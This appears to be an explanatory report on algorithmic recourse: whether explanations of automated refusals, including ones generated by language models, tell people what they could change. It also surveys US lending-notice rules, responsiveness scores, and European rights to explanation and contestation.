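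In one case, a family applies for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A model called Gemma-4-12B generated the explanation that the family's assets were too high. This is true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would refuse again because of the home.

Call a smallest set of facts that is enough for refusal a reason, leaving out what the person asked for. If C is the set of facts that an explanation cites and the person may change, Arunkumar shows that some change to those facts can win approval exactly when

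C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R.

The family's case has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, and the explanation cites nothing from the second. The first applicant under the invented lending rule is better off because the missing account and the single on-time payment together form one reason for rejection. Neither is enough alone, since changing the other can win approval. An explanation that cites either fact therefore gives the applicant something useful to change.

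Cases like the family's were the norm in the study. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of refusals with two or more reasons had no single correct reason that gave recourse. The exception was a set of permissions for GitHub, where the reasons overlapped.

When several reasons applied, the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases. Models with public weights and 27 to 32 billion parameters ranged from 44% to 97%, and those with 8 to 21 billion ranged from 23% to 70%. Much of the difference came from reasoning. Four of the models with public weights scored 40% to 77% at first, and 89% to 99% when they reasoned at length before answering. With four or more reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

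Checking that an explanation is true does not show whether it gives recourse. Arunkumar had three language models rate the explanations, and the models rated 84% to 89% of them highly for correctness. These ratings scored only 0.56 to 0.62 at separating explanations that gave recourse from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Arunkumar instead asked the models whether acting on the explanation would work, the best of the three scored 0.97.

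Asking a model to tell people what to change made almost no difference in the three smaller models given this instruction. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all 14 public models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

The scoring is lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would win approval, even a change it doesn't suggest. When the three smaller models were told to state what to change, 25% to 34% of their explanations passed, but following their advice exactly won approval in only 17% to 21% of cases. The scores also depend on another language model to identify the facts each explanation cites, although its results matched a human reader's for 95% of a sample of 200.

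In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by any change open to the applicant. These percentages are calculated over all possible combinations of facts, not over real applicants. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models' output for such people states that no change can help.

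## Recourse in the law on explaining and contesting decisions

### What American lenders must disclose

Congress has required lenders to explain refusals since 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must send a rejected applicant an adverse action notice with either the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or instructions for getting them.

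The lender does not have to say how the applicant could do better. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender can leave out how or why each one counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had lived there too briefly.

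The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant under the invented rule has defaulted, has no savings account and has made one on-time payment, and that half the people who just passed have an account and one on-time payment, while the other half have three payments and no account. On average, the people who just passed gained 1 point from accounts and 2 from payments, and lost nothing for defaults. The applicant is 3 points behind them on defaults and 1 point behind on each of the other factors.

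A notice listing all three factors would be accurate and lawful, since the commentary advises only against giving more than four reasons. But if the applicant then opened an account and paid every bill on time, the lender would refuse again, because the best possible score is 2.

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. A note warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the checklist of reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. Under that circular, a lender that refused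 someone because of their profession, for example, probably could not tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

According to both circulars, the purposes of the notices include exposing discrimination, letting people correct mistakes, and helping them improve their credit. Neither circular instructed lenders to determine whether an applicant could improve their credit.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance during its review. The duty to give specific reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the circulars had imposed no legal requirements of their own.

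A later rule changed Regulation B itself. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three main changes from April 2026, none of them to the content of notices. The most relevant to recourse is the removal of the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group more than others, even without intent to discriminate. Ustun and his co-authors had proposed auditing whether recourse is harder for one group to achieve than another. If the law requires intent, such an audit will be less useful to someone suing a lender.

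The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Two organisations challenged it in a federal court in Massachusetts in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data an AI system used in refusing them, and let them correct errors. The state has also adopted rules that define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS in *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Access to the data will help applicants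 whose files wrongly record a default, but applicants who did default may still not know, after seeing the data, whether anything could change the result.

### What the 2019 paper wanted from the law

Ustun, Spangher and Liu suggested putting a flipset in the adverse action notice, so applicants would see exact changes that lead to approval. They also proposed that regulators could require a recourse audit for any model used on a given population. Either requirement would go well beyond existing law, which lets a lender refuse someone for a reason they can never change, as long as the reason is lawful and the notice is accurate.

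They argued that models should provide recourse wherever equal opportunity laws apply, as in lending and hiring, and wherever people ought to have some control over a decision, as with social services. They did not assume a universal right to recourse in criminal justice, but treated it there as a matter of fair procedure. For a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, they wanted defendants to be able to change the prediction by clearing their records. Otherwise the model would mark some people as likely reoffenders because of their age alone.

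An audit can find problems before a lender adopts a model, but it covers only a sample. Producing a flipset for every rejected person would reveal the first one without recourse, because that person's flipset would be empty. For impact assessments, the paper suggests a simpler screen, which is to ask whether the people affected can change every feature, whatever its current value.

How well each of these duties worked would depend on who wrote the action set. A lender could overstate the recourse its model provides by assuming that applicants can raise their incomes almost without limit. Ustun, Spangher and Liu expected an audit to expose this because the required changes would have a very high cost, so a legal duty would have to cover cost as well as the existence of recourse. Such a duty would still not catch a lender that listed an immutable feature as actionable and assigned a low cost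 to changing it, so regulators would need to set or check the constraints themselves.

The authors also answered the worry that disclosure encourages gaming. American law already aims to teach people how to obtain credit, and credit bureaus offer simulators that show customers which actions would raise their scores.

### Assumptions behind reasons and advice

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argued in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that picking out a few features and leaving out the rest helps people only under assumptions that often fail. Their criticism covered both the legal approach, which lists principal reasons, and the technical one, which gives counterfactual explanations.

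Explanations that recommend changes to features assume that each change corresponds to a clear action. Someone told to increase their income might take a better-paid job, but they would then have spent less time with their employer, which the lender may also consider. Another assumption is that data on how features are distributed can show how hard those features are to change. The percentile costs in the 2019 paper rest on this assumption, although an expert can adjust them. Explanations also tend to treat features as if they mattered only to the decision in question, but moving house to get a loan would affect the rest of a person's life. Finally, advice can fail if the model changes, or if moving further in the recommended direction eventually makes the result worse.

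Causal and robust methods have since addressed some of these problems, but they require more knowledge or more effort. Effects on the rest of a person's life are harder to deal with. A lender can't account for them without asking about matters unrelated to the loan, and Barocas and his colleagues saw a paradox in intruding on people's lives to respect their autonomy. They also objected to the power a lender gains by choosing which features to mention. A full flipset would leave the lender less choice, but it would disclose more of the model.

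### Responsiveness scores

Lenders often use feature attribution, which scores each feature by its contribution to a prediction, to choose the reasons they give in a notice. SHAP, a common method, divides the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction among the features. For a linear rule with independent features, SHAP compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. The commentary also allows that comparison. The commentary's example methods date from 1982, according to the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived post about AI and adverse action notices.

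Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, proposed scoring features by whether changing them would help. For feature j, the responsiveness score is

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = +1 | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) ),

where Aⱼ(x) contains every change the person can make through that feature alone, together with any certain side effects. Each change counts as equally likely, so the score is the share of them that lead to approval. An auditor can calculate it for any model by listing the points reachable through one feature, or a random sample of them, and submitting these to the model.

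Under the invented rule, the first applicant's only possible change to the savings account is to open one, which leads to approval, so the account scores 1. On-time payments can rise from one to two or three, but only three leads to approval, so payments score 1/2. Every score is 0 for the applicant who has defaulted.

A feature that scores 0 can still help when it changes together with another. The applicant with no account, no on-time payments and no default reaches only 2 points by opening an account, so the account scores 0 unless it brings automatic payment. On-time payments score 1/3, since only the full three are enough. Yet an account and one on-time payment are together enough for approval, and may be easier than three payments. If every feature scores 0, either the prediction is fixed or the person must change several features at once, and finding out which requires checking combinations.

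Cheon and colleagues used the three credit datasets from the 2023 audit and gave each rejected person up to four reasons. The table shows their results for logistic regression. The first column of figures gives the share of rejected people who could get approved by changing one feature. The other columns give the share whose explanation named no feature that could get them approved if changed alone.

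| Dataset | One change is enough | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, actionable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO HELOC | 41.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 65.5% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

The HELOC figures understate how well the attribution methods did. On that dataset, 22.2% of rejected people had fixed predictions and 36.8% had to change at least two features, so 59% of explanations would have failed this test whichever features they named. Some of those explanations might still have been useful if they named two features that work together. Among the 41.0% who could succeed by changing one feature, SHAP named a helpful feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%.

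The German credit result is harder to excuse because nearly three-quarters of rejected people needed to change only one feature, yet SHAP never highlighted one that would work. It did so badly partly because only nine of the dataset's 36 features can change. Removing the immutable features helped, but 65.1% of SHAP's explanations still contained nothing useful, because changing a mutable feature may not affect a particular person's result.

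Explanations that use responsiveness scores, by design, name only helpful features, so they passed the test every time. They also leave out people whom no single change would help. Because the researchers imposed only constraints that apply to everybody, the scores are upper limits on what people can do in practice.

The commentary allows a notice to omit the direction and size of the change, so naming a helpful feature may not be enough. Cheon and colleagues also trained an XGBoost model on the continuous features of the Give Me Some Credit dataset, and it rejected 23,459 people. One of them was using 99% of their available credit. Reducing this to 66% would have led to approval, but reducing it to 55% would not, and approval became possible again only at just above 50%. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could be approved through a change in income only by earning at least $581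 less. Fewer than 7% of the explanations from SHAP or LIME named even one feature that helped, kept helping beyond some threshold, and had to change in the direction people would expect.

Cheon and colleagues present responsiveness scores as a replacement for SHAP and LIME. They suggest withholding explanations from people with fixed predictions and notifying developers or regulators instead. Withholding explanations conflicts with American law, because under the CFPB commentary lenders cannot omit a principal reason for refusal. It could also harm applicants. If the recorded default is an error, the applicant needs to know that it was the reason, since correcting it would give them the same options as the first applicant. A notice that gave the true reasons and separately listed helpful changes would avoid both problems, and would be close to what the 2019 paper proposed.

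### European rights to an explanation

European law links explanation more directly to contesting a decision as wrong or unlawful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are made entirely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

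In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to process their data, and that a complicated formula would not meet this requirement. It added that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

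This is a counterfactual explanation, which the Court offered as one acceptable form but did not require. The Court also did not limit the different data to things a person can change. A lender could tell the applicant who has defaulted that a clean record and a savings account would have led to approval. That explanation may be useful to someone who disputes the default, but it gives no recourse to someone who doesn't.

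Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the explanation does not have to include a way to obtain a better outcome. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right.

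### Adapting to a rule or challenging it

An applicant who uses recourse accepts the lender's rule and tries to meet it. An applicant who contests the decision might argue that the default never happened, that an old default should no longer count, or that the law forbids the lender from considering some other factor. If the challenge succeeds, the lender has to change something.

In *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that people need to be able to make long-term plans and to trust the institutions that affect those plans, and that both depend on having a way to reverse unfavourable decisions. On this view, recourse is valuable even to people who never use it, just as a right of appeal reassures someone who expects to win. Their definition of recourse includes reversals by bureaucracies, whereas Ustun's holds the model fixed.

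Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that American law should give people a right to challenge significant automated decisions, as European law does. Such a right can expose errors and force an institution to defend its reasons, which recourse does not do. A lender could use an unjustified factor and still offer everyone an easy way around it, and applicants who took it would have less reason to complain. But contesting a decision takes time and often legal help, and an applicant who could qualify by opening a savings account may prefer getting a loan next month to disputing the scoring rule.

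The 2019 paper connects the two in a brief remark. Ustun, Spangher and Liu suggest that if a person has 16 ways to change a model's prediction and 15 of them are legally contestable, the model itself may be contestable. A flipset would then be evidence of what the lender demands of people. The paper does not develop a legal test, and counting the ways to change a prediction would be a poor one, because one easy, lawful way may matter more to an applicant than 15 others.

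A method that changes only actionable features can also miss the best evidence for contesting a decision. In the law school experiment by Wachter and colleagues, for example, an auditor who held race constant might have missed its influence on the prediction. Someone who wants to contest a decision therefore needs counterfactuals that recourse methods exclude. But a recourse audit can identify people who cannot change their predictions through their own actions. A challenge may be their only way to get a different result while the model stays in use.

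### Evidence of influence on policy

The CFPB published its two circulars on lenders' use of complex models after the 2019 paper. Their notes cite statutes, regulations, court cases and other government documents, but no research on recourse. The CFPB took the idea that notices should help people improve their credit from a 1976 Senate report. The documented influence is that of the law on the research, since Ustun, Spangher and Liu cited the notice requirement as a precedent for their own proposals.

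The EU's GDPR dates from 2016, before Ustun's first paper on recourse. The Court's suggestion about different data most resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues designed with the GDPR in mind, though the resemblance does not prove that they influenced the Court. Lawmakers and recourse researchers both want people to be able to respond to decisions about them, but there is no evidence that Ustun's work shaped these laws.
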